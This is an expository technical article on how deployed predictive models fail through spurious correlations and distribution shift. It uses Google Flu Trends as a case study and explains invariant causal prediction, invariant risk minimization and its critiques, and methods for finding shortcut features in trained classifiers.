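# Detecting spurious correlations and early warning signals of regime shift in deployed predictive models

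## What can go wrong when a predictive model meets new data

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses known facts about a case to estimate an unknown one. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may develop sepsis, electricity companies to forecast demand, and websites to filter abusive comments. A model that was accurate on past cases will be as accurate on new ones only if they resemble the past cases in the respects the model depends on. That resemblance can fail because the model relies on a spurious correlation, a relation that held in the past data for reasons that may not last, or because the process that generates the data changes. Sometimes this change is abrupt and lasting, which researchers call a regime shift. Statisticians, computer scientists and ecologists have developed methods for finding fragile correlations before they fail, detecting a change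 soon after it begins and, in some systems, anticipating it.

Google Flu Trends, a public service that Google ran from 2008 to 2015, had both problems, and outside researchers have documented its failures in unusual detail.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the percentage of visits that involve influenza-like illness. It publishes the figure each week, with a lag of one to two weeks. Google's engineers wanted to use search queries to estimate the current week's figure with a lag of about a day.

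*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* introduced the method. It tested 50 million of the most common search queries in the United States separately, measuring how closely each one's weekly frequency tracked the CDC's flu figures in nine regions. It then ranked the queries by average correlation and added the best ones together, one at a time. The sum of the top 45 queries gave the best results on held-out weeks. Performance dropped steeply after adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

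The engineers judged their 50 million candidate queries against only 1,152 data points, from 128 weeks in each of nine regions. The effective amount of evidence was even smaller, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other and all the weeks came from four flu seasons. Any query that rose every winter and fell every spring would fit well, whatever people's reasons for typing it. "High school basketball" reached the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. It was not among the final 45, but a search about bronchitis can have the same defect less obviously, by tracking winter respiratory infections in general more than influenza.

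The model's estimates for the 2007–08 season, which the engineers had kept out of the fitting, had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But that season was another ordinary winter. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the five years of data behind the model contained only seasonal outbreaks, so nobody could yet check how it would perform in any other kind.

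In April 2009, a new strain of influenza, swine flu, reached the United States out of season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the size of each outbreak by adding up how far the percentage of visits for flu-like illness rose above the seasonal baseline each week. For the spring wave, the national total was 10.3 in the surveillance data and 0.3 in Google Flu Trends' estimates. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York peaked at 1.4%.

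Much of the error came from the mix of queries in the model. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, sorted these queries by topic. Searches about complications of flu and their symptoms, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, made up 48% of the model's search volume, compared with 8% for searches about the symptoms of flu itself. During the pandemic, the query "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures closely, but people searched for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia much less than the amount of illness implied. The reason is less clear, but Cook and colleagues suggest the summer timing and changes in how readily people sought care.

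Google had judged the model by correlation, which was a poor guide to this failure. Olson and colleagues found that the estimates still explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures during the spring wave. This was possible because correlation ignores differences in level and scale. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correlate perfectly with observations of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The correlation also depends heavily on which weeks are included. When Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense news coverage, they obtained a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave.

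In September 2009 Google introduced a new model that used about 160 search queries, with flu symptoms making up 69% of the query volume. It tracked the shape of the autumn wave closely but underestimated its size by about a quarter. Later it began to overestimate. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, reports overestimates in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The largest error came in the week of January 13, 2013, when Google estimated 10.56% of visits and the CDC reported 4.52%. Olson and colleagues put Google's total for the whole 2012–13 season at 2.68 times the official one.

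*Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google, argues that the model overestimated flu because heavy news coverage led worried people to search for it. Google had software to remove sudden jumps in search traffic, but it was designed for spikes of three to seven days, and this surge lasted a season. The engineers had also not retrained the model since 2009, because it had seemed to work. Retraining alone would have removed part of the error. The same method, fitted to data through 2012, gave an estimate of 8.21% for the worst week, which reduces the overestimate from 6.0 percentage points to 3.7.

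Lazer and colleagues doubted that news coverage was the main cause. In the first week of 2012, a year before the heavy coverage, the estimate was already about 65% above the CDC's. They also noted that the 2009 model had performed relatively well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic. This argument is weaker, since Google had used data from both periods to fit that model. They suspected Google's changes to the search engine instead. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as fever. Either change could have raised the number of flu-related searches without any change in the amount of flu. Google kept the list of queries secret, so outsiders could not determine the cause.

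The errors were autocorrelated, meaning that an overestimate in one week made an overestimate in the next week likely, and their size varied with the time of year. Google changed the model again in autumn 2013. Lazer and colleagues found that the new estimates were too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and that the errors were autocorrelated nationally and in nine of ten regions.

Errors of this kind are partly predictable, so a forecaster can use recent errors to correct part of the next one. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, did this with a second model that took the official and Google figures for the previous three weeks as inputs. It reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Katsikopoulos and colleagues used a much cruder rule, which predicted that each week's figure would equal the CDC's figure for the week before.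 From 2007 to 2015, this rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. With the CDC's initial, incomplete reports instead of its final ones, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

For most of the time it ran, Google Flu Trends used CDC data, the best evidence of its accuracy, only for training. Stefansen (2014) acknowledged this in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* and announced a model that would also take in official figures as the season progressed. That model ran for one season. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it was closing the public site and transferring the search data to research groups.

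### Labels, risk and reliance

The *label* is the true outcome that a model is meant to predict. For Google Flu Trends, it was the CDC's figure, which arrived a week or two late. In other settings, the label arrives years later or never. For example, a doctor who treats a patient because of a model's warning may never learn whether the patient would have fallen ill without treatment.

*Risk* is a model's expected loss on a given distribution of data. If X stands for the inputs, Y for the label, f for the model and P for the distribution, then

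R(f, P) = E_P[ loss(f(X), Y) ].

When the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A model's risk depends on the distribution of the data, so a figure from a validation set estimates the risk only on the distribution the set came from. An *environment* is a source or period of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one year. The winters of 2003 to 2008 were fairly similar environments, but the spring of 2009 was very different from them.

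A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, is an input property that predicts the label in the training data through a relation that need not hold elsewhere. Researchers disagree about the precise definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) contrasts spurious features with core features, which remain predictive in every environment, and formally defines a spurious attribute as one that does not truly predict the class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) objects to such definitions because a feature can match the label perfectly in a dataset and still be spurious. It instead defines spuriousness relative to the model's intended task. In bird photographs, for example, a watery background is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but relevant if the task is to recognise its habitat. A statistic computed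 from one dataset therefore cannot establish that a feature is safe to rely on.

*Reliance* is how much a model's prediction changes when a feature changes. It is distinct from the feature's correlation with the label. In Google Flu Trends, for example, searches for high school basketball correlated strongly with flu, but they were not in the model, so its reliance on them was zero. Searches for complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the model's search volume. The engineers summed the queries, so each one influenced the estimate in proportion to its volume. If people had made half as many searches for complications, the sum would have fallen by 21%, and the flu estimate would have fallen too.

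### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The common names for shifts refer to the part that changes and the part that stays fixed.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward will see older patients, but the chance of a fall at any given age need not change. A fall-prediction model's average error can still rise if the model was already less accurate for older patients, since they now make up a larger share of the cases.

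*Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose that 90% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If one patient in ten has flu, a patient with a fever has a 50% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share to one in two, that chance rises to 90%, even though flu causes fever as often as before. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) as well. The separate name is useful because a stable P(X|Y) lets us calculate the correction, as above.

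*Concept shift*, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, when news coverage prompts healthy people to look up flu remedies, a given volume of searches implies less illness than it used to. The two real cases of concept drift in *Some models are useful, but when?* (Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues, 2024) are Google Flu Trends and a policy change that caused rapid swings in the cost of electricity.

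These definitions don't specify how fast a change happens or whether it lasts. A *regime shift* is an abrupt and lasting change in the process that generates the data. The electricity case was abrupt. A slow change in people's search habits over several years would be gradual drift, even if it eventually did as much damage. A three-day surge of searches after a news story is not a regime shift because it doesn't last. Google's spike detectors were a reasonable response to that kind of abrupt, temporary change.

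The speed of drift determines how useful recent data is for correcting a model. Under gradual drift, last month's errors are a fair guide to this month's, so an operator can recalibrate the model with a small sample of new labels. A correction estimated before an abrupt change may be useless afterward. Hoffman and colleagues therefore expect recalibration to do worse than a full refit when drift is rapid.

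### An example with two features

An artificial example shows why a model can depend on a fragile feature even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two features, C and S, also take the values +1 or −1. C matches the label in 80% of cases, and S matches it in 95%. The features are independent given the label, so knowing whether C matches it doesn't help predict whether S does.

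The most accurate rule predicts whichever label is more probable given C and S. Because the outcomes are balanced and the features independent given the label, the log odds are a sum with one term for each feature:

log [ P(Y=+1 | C, S) / P(Y=−1 | C, S) ] = C · log(0.80/0.20) + S · log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.39 C + 2.94 S.

The term for S is more than twice as large as the term for C, so S alone determines the sign of the sum, and the most accurate rule always follows S. C affects only how confident the model should be. S is right with probability 98.7% when the features agree, which happens in 77% of cases, and with probability 82.6% when they disagree. The weighted average is 95%, the same as the accuracy of S alone.

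Suppose that S becomes uninformative, so that it matches the label only half the time and is independent of C. The accuracy of a rule that follows S falls from 95% to 50%, while a rule that follows C stays at 80%. This is a concept shift because the probability that S is right when C and S disagree drops from 82.6% to 20%. A model fitted before the change will still output the old probability.

More training data from the original environment would not have prevented this, because S is the better predictor there. Ordinary training minimises average loss over the available data, which Jiang and colleagues give as one reason models pick up spurious features. Steinmann and colleagues add that a shortcut can be more predictive in the available data than the relevant features, and S is such a shortcut. Even if S's match rate starts to decline slowly, S remains the better single predictor until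 the rate falls below 80%, so an operator who switched to C at the first sign of decline would lose accuracy.

### Three tasks

Protecting a model against such a failure involves three tasks, which need different evidence.

An analyst can look for a model's weaknesses before anything has changed by asking which relation could fail. In the example, it is the relation between S and the label, but the analyst cannot learn this from the original data. That requires either knowledge of how S comes to match the label or data from elsewhere, as in tests that compare environments. In 2008, Google could have asked whether searches about pneumonia would still track influenza in an outbreak outside winter. A correct answer would have exposed the weakness but would not have indicated when such an outbreak would come.

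Detecting a change requires data from after the change, so some delay is unavoidable. The CDC's figures arrived within two weeks, and anyone who regularly compared them with Google's estimates could have noticed well before the winter of 2012–13 that a run of overestimates had begun in August 2011. This kind of alarm does not identify the cause. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, S may have lost its meaning, but a fault in recording the labels could produce the same fall.

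A change can be forecast only if its approach leaves a trace in data collected beforehand. Some systems leave such a trace because they recover more slowly from small disturbances as their stable state weakens, which is called critical slowing down. But many of the changes that break predictive models do not build up this way. If S fails overnight because a supplier has altered a file format, the previous day's data will look normal. Similarly, American search logs from the winter of 2008–09 could hardly have contained a sign of a virus that had not yet reached the country.

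## Finding unstable features by comparing environments

In the two-feature example, data from a second environment may show that S is the unstable feature. If the relation between a feature and the label has differed between past environments, that relation depends on something that varies and may vary again. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that analysts routinely destroy this evidence by shuffling data from different sources together before they train and test a model.

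Suppose the data come from two hospitals, A and B. C matches the label in 80% of cases at both, while S matches it in 95% of cases at A and 75% at B. With 100 patients from each hospital, the gap in S's match rate is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Pooling the data hides this gap. If the hospitals contribute equally, S matches the label in 85% of the combined cases, still more often than C, so a model fitted to the combined data will rely on S.

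However, checking features one at a time can be misleading. Suppose age and smoking both raise the risk of a disease, and smokers are older at one hospital than at the other. The risk among smokers will differ between the hospitals, even though smokers of the same age have the same risk at both. Smoking looks unstable only because the comparison leaves out age.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, solved this problem by testing whole subsets of features. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

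1. For each subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the outcome given that subset has the same distribution in every environment.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
3. Output the features that belong to all the subsets kept.

The table applies the first step to the two hospitals, assuming that half the patients at each have Y = +1.

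| Subset | Case compared | P(Y = +1) at A | P(Y = +1) at B | Same distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | All patients | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| C | C = +1 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| S | S = +1 | 95% | 75% | No |
| C and S | C = +1, S = −1 | 17% | 57% | No |

The method keeps the empty subset and the subset containing C. They share no features, so the method outputs nothing. The outcome is equally frequent at both hospitals, so there is no difference for C to explain.

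Now suppose that C is +1 for 50% of patients at A and 70% at B, and that the label still matches C in 80% of cases at both. The share of patients with Y = +1 is then 50% at A and 62% at B. Given enough data, the test rejects the empty subset and leaves only the subset containing C, so the method outputs C. With 100 patients per hospital, however, the gap of 12 percentage points is 1.7 standard errors, so more than half the time the method would output nothing, and in this example selecting C takes more data than showing that S is unstable.

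The method's guarantee concerns false selections. Let S\* be a set of features that determines the outcome in the same way everywhere, so that Y = g(X_S\*, ε), where the function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment and ε is independent of the features in S\*. If Ŝ is the method's output, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α.

If the method keeps S\*, the features common to all the kept subsets must lie inside S\*. A valid test wrongly rejects S\* with probability at most α. The guarantee depends only on the test of S\*, so it needs no correction for the number of subsets.

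The direct causes of the outcome form such a set if the environments change only the features, without acting on the outcome directly or altering how it responds to its causes. The basic version also requires that no unrecorded cause affects both the outcome and its recorded causes. The analyst must not define the environments by the outcome or by anything it affects. Under this rule, the analyst could split sepsis patients by year of admission but not by whether they later went to intensive care.

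The guarantee does not cover features that the method leaves out. It may miss a stable feature because the environments were too similar or the samples too small. With a single environment, it selects nothing because it has nothing to compare. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, notes that the method's power grows as the environments become more varied, and suggests using blocks of consecutive time as environments when all the data come from one source. Two random halves of a dataset would not help, because they have the same distribution. An analyst looking for spurious features should therefore study which subsets the test rejected, as well as the final output.

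The choice of test also matters. For linear models, one procedure from Peters and colleagues fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. For logistic regression they suggest comparing means, which would miss the instability of S here. A model fitted to S in the pooled data gives Y = +1 a probability of 85% when S is +1 and 15% when S is −1. At hospital A the correct figures are 95% and 5%. The two errors cancel, and the same happens at B, so the mean residual is zero at both hospitals. Comparing mean squared residuals would reveal the difference, since they are 0.06 at A and 0.20 at B.

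The search takes most of the computation, because p features have 2^p subsets, or about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. The search can stop early if the test accepts the empty subset or two subsets with no feature in common, because the output is then certain to be empty. If the analyst assumes that at most three features out of 100 matter, about 167,000 subsets remain. The analyst can also discard features beforehand with an ordinary variable selection method. If that step keeps all of S\* with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee falls only to 1 − 2α.

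### Invariant risk minimization

Testing subsets makes sense when the features are things like age or blood pressure. In an image the inputs are pixels, and no subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the stable features by optimization. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation Φ of the inputs such that one classifier w, applied to Φ, is the best possible in every training environment at once. If R_e is the risk in environment e, the objective is to

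minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimising R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

This is hard to solve because every constraint is an optimization problem of its own. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ · [ dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 ]² } over Φ.

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down by the same factor would not reduce the risk in that environment. The weight λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

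In the hospital example, with the loss ½(prediction − Y)² and the prediction a·S, the derivative used in the penalty is a(a − m), where m, the average of S·Y, is 0.9 at A and 0.5 at B. Only a = 0 makes the derivative zero at both hospitals. The average of C·Y is 0.6 at both, so the prediction 0.6·C has no penalty. Ordinary training would favor 0.7·S over 0.6·C, because its risks at the two hospitals sum to 0.51 rather than 0.64. But 0.7·S has a total penalty of 0.039 before weighting, so 0.6·C has the lower IRM objective once λ exceeds about 3.3.

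Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. The colour agreed with it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far from the 75% that a model would achieve if it identified every shape correctly and ignored colour.

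Later theoretical work was much less encouraging. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which the stable and unstable features both follow normal distributions. When the inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. With 100 such dimensions, it needs at least 101 hospitals. With fewer, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies every constraint and has a lower training risk than the right predictor. For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features on almost all the training data, and so incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like an ordinary model on data far from the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had been unable to prove a guarantee for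 this case.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can fail even with two binary features. In their example, C matches the label 90% of the time, while S matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. The test risk is 0.18 for the ideal version of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. The practical penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and a predictor that relies on S can pass that check in every environment. Adding more environments of the same sort does not remove the problem. For the two hospitals, where C matches the label 80% of the time, their equations have no such false solution among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically. One appears when C's match rate exceeds about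 85%.

Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ and the other settings by looking at accuracy in the test environment, which an operator does not have in advance. Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random instead. IRM still did much better than ordinary training on the original Colored MNIST task, but the model chosen using only the training environments did worse in the test environment than always predicting zero. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that the original IRM code did no better than ordinary training on another coloured-digit task, although a model given greyscale images solved it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites several broader benchmarks in which ordinary training matched or beat methods designed to resist shifts between environments.

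Defenders of IRM can reply that much of this criticism concerns the algorithm rather than the principle. Kamath and colleagues proved that two environments are almost always enough for the ideal version if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments' probabilities are analytic (very smooth) functions of some parameter. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the difficult optimization with a game between environments and reports similar or better accuracy with much less variation between runs. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) still defends invariance as a way to separate stable relations from accidental ones. But the principle is of limited use to an operator who cannot tell whether training has achieved invariance. With a dozen meaningful features, testing subsets is safer, because a lack of evidence leads to an empty output instead of a model that only looks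 invariant.

### When nobody recorded the environments

Both methods require knowing which environment each case came from. Suppose the two hospitals' records have been merged and the hospital names lost. In the merged data, both features match the label in 68% of cases, only S does in 17%, only C in 12%, and neither in 3%. Two other hospitals could produce the same figures if S matched the label 85% of the time at both, and C matched it 90% of the time at one and 70% at the other. S would then be the stable feature. No algorithm can correctly identify the stable feature for both pairs of hospitals, because the merged data would be identical.

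Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that this problem is general. For any such mixture of environments, some other process produces the same data with different stable features. They also built a reversed Colored MNIST, in which colour is stable and shape is not. A method that infers environments from a first model's errors reached 67.2% test accuracy on the original task and 17.8% on the reversed one. IRM, given the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. In *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), inferred environments sometimes worked better than the true ones, but this was on the original task, which suits the method's assumptions. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) extends the impossibility argument to graph data, where two methods that infer environments did worse than ordinary training.

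Extra information such as a date or location can make the problem solvable. Lin and colleagues give two conditions. Once the stable features are known, the extra information must not help predict the label, and every spurious feature must be unstable under some way of dividing the data by that information. They prove that these conditions are sufficient and, under some further assumptions, necessary for their method to select the right features.

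In one of their experiments, models learned to predict the prices of houses built before 1950 and were then tested on newer houses. Using the year of construction to infer environments reduced the mean squared error from 0.48 to 0.33. In another, models trained on other continents classified land cover in Africa from satellite data. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 66.1% when the method used location and 62.5% when it used climate. They explain that climate did less well because it helps predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition. The easiest precaution for an operator is to keep the date and source of every record.

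### What comparison cannot find

Comparing environments cannot expose a spurious correlation that they all share. If both hospitals buy the same software and S matches the label 95% of the time at each, nothing in the data shows that S is fragile. Invariant causal prediction could still select C alone, given enough data and a difference in C between the hospitals. IRM would use both features, because S lowers the risk and incurs no penalty. Google Flu Trends had data from nine regions, but flu season fell in winter in all of them, so comparing regions would not have separated influenza from other winter illnesses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies IRM in text classification, explicitly requires spurious correlations to vary across the training environments.

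Comparing environments can also miss a feature that identifies the environment. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that relied on markers in chest X-rays that differed between hospitals and correlated with how common pneumonia was at each. If each marker appears at only one hospital, the analyst can't compare patients with the same marker across hospitals. The analyst can still detect the problem by checking whether the marker predicts pneumonia within a single hospital.

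Past environments also cannot show what a new cause will do. Bühlmann stresses that the tests cover only the environments in the data. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which even infinitely many training environments are not enough, because the relation changes only outside their range. Google began suggesting related search terms in 2011, which could have altered a relation between searches and illness that had held in every earlier season and region.

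Hidden confounding is another problem. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test when a patient looks unwell, and nobody records how the patient looked. The order then predicts sepsis. If doctors at both hospitals follow the same habit, the relation looks stable, but it will weaken at a hospital that tests everyone on admission. If an unrecorded cause varies between the hospitals, the statistical test may reject every subset of features, including the one that contains all the recorded causes. Peters and colleagues offer a weaker test that allows some hidden confounding. It requires only that the outcome minus the causal effects of the features has the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee still holds if the environment does not affect the hidden cause, but the computation is much harder because ordinary regression no longer gives the right coefficients.

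### Unstable features can still be useful

An unstable feature can still improve predictions, so instability alone is not a reason to remove it. At hospital A, dropping S would reduce accuracy from 95% to 80%. At hospital B, the most accurate rule follows C whether or not S is available, but S still improves the probabilities. A patient there with C = +1 has a 92% chance of Y = +1 if S is also +1, and a 57% chance if it is not.

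A predictor that uses only stable features gives up some accuracy in familiar conditions for protection when conditions change. Bühlmann shows that in linear models the causal predictor minimises the worst-case risk when the features can change in arbitrary ways, which is a much stronger requirement than doing well on average. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, using data where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. Ordinary training reached 91.0% accuracy on the training data and 47.6% in the worst test environment, while IRM with known environments reached 81.3% and 75.0%.

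Whether a model should follow the stable feature C or the unstable feature S depends on how often S's relation to the label fails and how much harm the resulting errors do. Suppose C matches the label 80% of the time, while S matches it 95% of the time when its relation holds and 50% after it breaks. A model that follows S is then more accurate on average if the relation holds in more than two thirds of cases. If errors during a failure are especially harmful, the relation has to hold in a larger share of cases to justify using S.

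## Searching a trained model for unknown spurious features

An analyst can still examine the trained model when comparing environments is no help, either because there is only one environment or because they all share the same spurious correlation. The model's mistakes, its internal representation of the inputs and software-generated explanations of its predictions all provide some evidence of what it relies on, even when nobody has a particular feature in mind. Most research on this subject uses images, where a person can often see that a shortcut such as a watermark has nothing to do with the task.

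### Clustering the mistakes

A model that relies on a spurious feature makes most of its mistakes where the feature points to the wrong label. These cases are rare in the original data, so they hardly affect average accuracy. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among groups defined by label and presence of the feature. In the two-feature example, the rule that follows S averages 95% accuracy, but it is wrong whenever S and the label disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The rule that follows C is 80% accurate in all four groups.

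The usual test dataset is Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. In the training data, about 95% of landbirds appear on land and about 95% of waterbirds appear on water. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained an ordinary image classifier on Waterbirds. Its accuracy was 99.7% for landbirds on land but only 57.3% for waterbirds on land.

Worst-group accuracy measures the damage only from features that somebody has already named, so analysts use slice discovery to look for groups that have not been identified. It takes labelled held-out cases, the model's predictions for them, and an embedding of each case, which is a list of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar inputs get similar lists. An algorithm clusters the cases, and the analyst looks for a property that the cases in each high-error cluster share. On Waterbirds,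 one of these clusters might consist of ducks in front of trees.

Some methods also name the property. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) describes B2T, which looks for concepts that are more common among misclassified validation images. On the Waterbirds dataset, B2T linked "forest" and "woods" to landbirds, and "ocean" and "surfer" to waterbirds.

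An analyst who searches many clusters will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate everywhere, and the analyst divides 1,000 cases at random into 50 clusters of 20. The chance that at least one cluster has an error rate of 20% or more is about 55%. An algorithm that uses the errors to form the clusters will produce even more false leads. The analyst should therefore describe the suspicious cluster in words, collect new cases that fit the description and measure the error rate on those.

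Slice discovery fails completely if the held-out data contain no counterexamples. If every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, a model that uses only the background makes no mistakes for the method to cluster.

### Inferring groups from hard examples

The training data usually contain more counterexamples than the held-out data, but a large neural network eventually learns to classify almost all its training cases correctly, including these. Methods that infer groups from training data therefore tend to examine the model early in training. Just Train Twice stops training a first model early, treats the cases it gets wrong as likely counterexamples, and gives them more weight when training a second model. SPARE clusters the model's outputs after one or two passes through the data. Both methods depend on choosing the right time to do this, and Kumar notes that researchers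 usually choose it using validation data that already have group labels.

Kumar proposed a test for models that have already been trained. It assumes that a network classifies most waterbirds by a general rule about water but has to memorise the few on land one by one, and that memorised predictions change more easily. The procedure blurs each training image enough to remove fine detail and checks whether the predicted class changes. It then splits each class by whether the prediction changed and trains a new model, sampling all the resulting groups equally often.

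The blur changed the predictions for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the ordinary combinations are much more common, only 169 of the 462 flagged images were true counterexamples. Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same procedure reached 85.8% with the true group labels.

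The method can tolerate so many false positives because rebalancing makes them matter much less. About 39 of the 76 flagged waterbirds were on land. Giving the flagged images half of the total weight in their class raises the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 26%, and the share of landbirds on water from 5% to about 18%. The backgrounds are still far from balanced, but the new model trains on enough counterexamples to make the background a much less reliable guide.

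These results come from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not try different amounts of blur or compare the method with others under the same conditions. A more basic limitation is that the method outputs a set of images, and an image can be fragile because the bird is small or partly hidden, or because its label is wrong. Difficulty is also not enough to tell which feature is spurious, as the reversed Colored MNIST experiment showed.

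### Reading shortcuts from the weights

Păduraru and colleagues developed a method, BEE, that can find a shortcut without any counterexamples. It needs a pretrained model that places inputs and words in the same embedding space. CLIP, for example, gives a photograph of a fire truck and the words "fire truck" similar embeddings. BEE has four steps:

1. Set the initial weights for each class to the embedding of the class name, then train this single layer of weights on the dataset.
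2. Generate captions for the training images and extract keywords from them. For text data, take the keywords directly from the text.
3. Use a language model and a dictionary database to remove keywords that are related to any of the classes.
4. Score each remaining concept against each class, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

If w_k is the trained weight vector for class k and M(c) is the embedding of concept c, the score is

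s(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min_j w_j · M(c),

where the minimum is over all classes j. The subtraction lowers the scores of concepts that resemble every class. If "firefighter" has products of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05 with the weights for three classes, its score for the first class is 0.25.

Training moves the weights for "fire truck" towards the embeddings of fire truck photographs. If many of these photographs also show firefighters, the weights move towards "firefighter" as well. This can happen even if every firefighter in the data appears with a truck, and then no mistake the model makes on that data would reveal the problem.

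Păduraru and colleagues checked the shortcuts that BEE found in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by generating 1,000 images for each of several descriptions. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every image that showed one alone. When firefighters stood beside the peafowl, accuracy fell to 5.3%, and the classifier answered "fire truck" for 93.4% of the images, although there was no truck. When shrimp and pasta appeared beside a Bernese mountain dog, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 10.6%, but the classifier answered "American lobster", the class that BEE had linked to shrimp, for only 37.2% of the images. More than half the answers were neither class, so the pasta, a less prominent dog or something else may have caused some of the fall.

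These drops are probably near the upper end of the range for such features. In a small check with images from a different generator, adding a firefighter reduced accuracy on peafowl from 100% to 50%. In radiology notes, BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding", but adding the phrase to every note reduced the share of abnormal cases that the classifier caught by only 2.2%.

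In a stronger test of the method, Păduraru and colleagues removed all counterexamples (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) from the training data, then trained a classifier with a penalty for associating BEE's concepts with one class more than another. Worst-group accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary training and 46.6% when the penalty used random concepts that had passed the same filter. Group DRO, a popular method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, reached only 38.9% because there were no counterexamples to weight. On a dataset of online comments, BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 18.6% to 31.3%. On celebrity photographs, where hair colour was correlated with gender, worst-group accuracy was 10.4%, hardly better than the 9.6% from ordinary training.

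The score uses the final weights without subtracting the initial ones, so a concept can score highly because CLIP already associated it with the class name, regardless of the new dataset. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally separate CLIP's influence from the dataset's, but they argue that the dataset matters more because the same images also misled classifiers trained without CLIP. On the images of peafowl with firefighters, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was 30.1% accurate, and the more recent Swin-B was 81.5% accurate.

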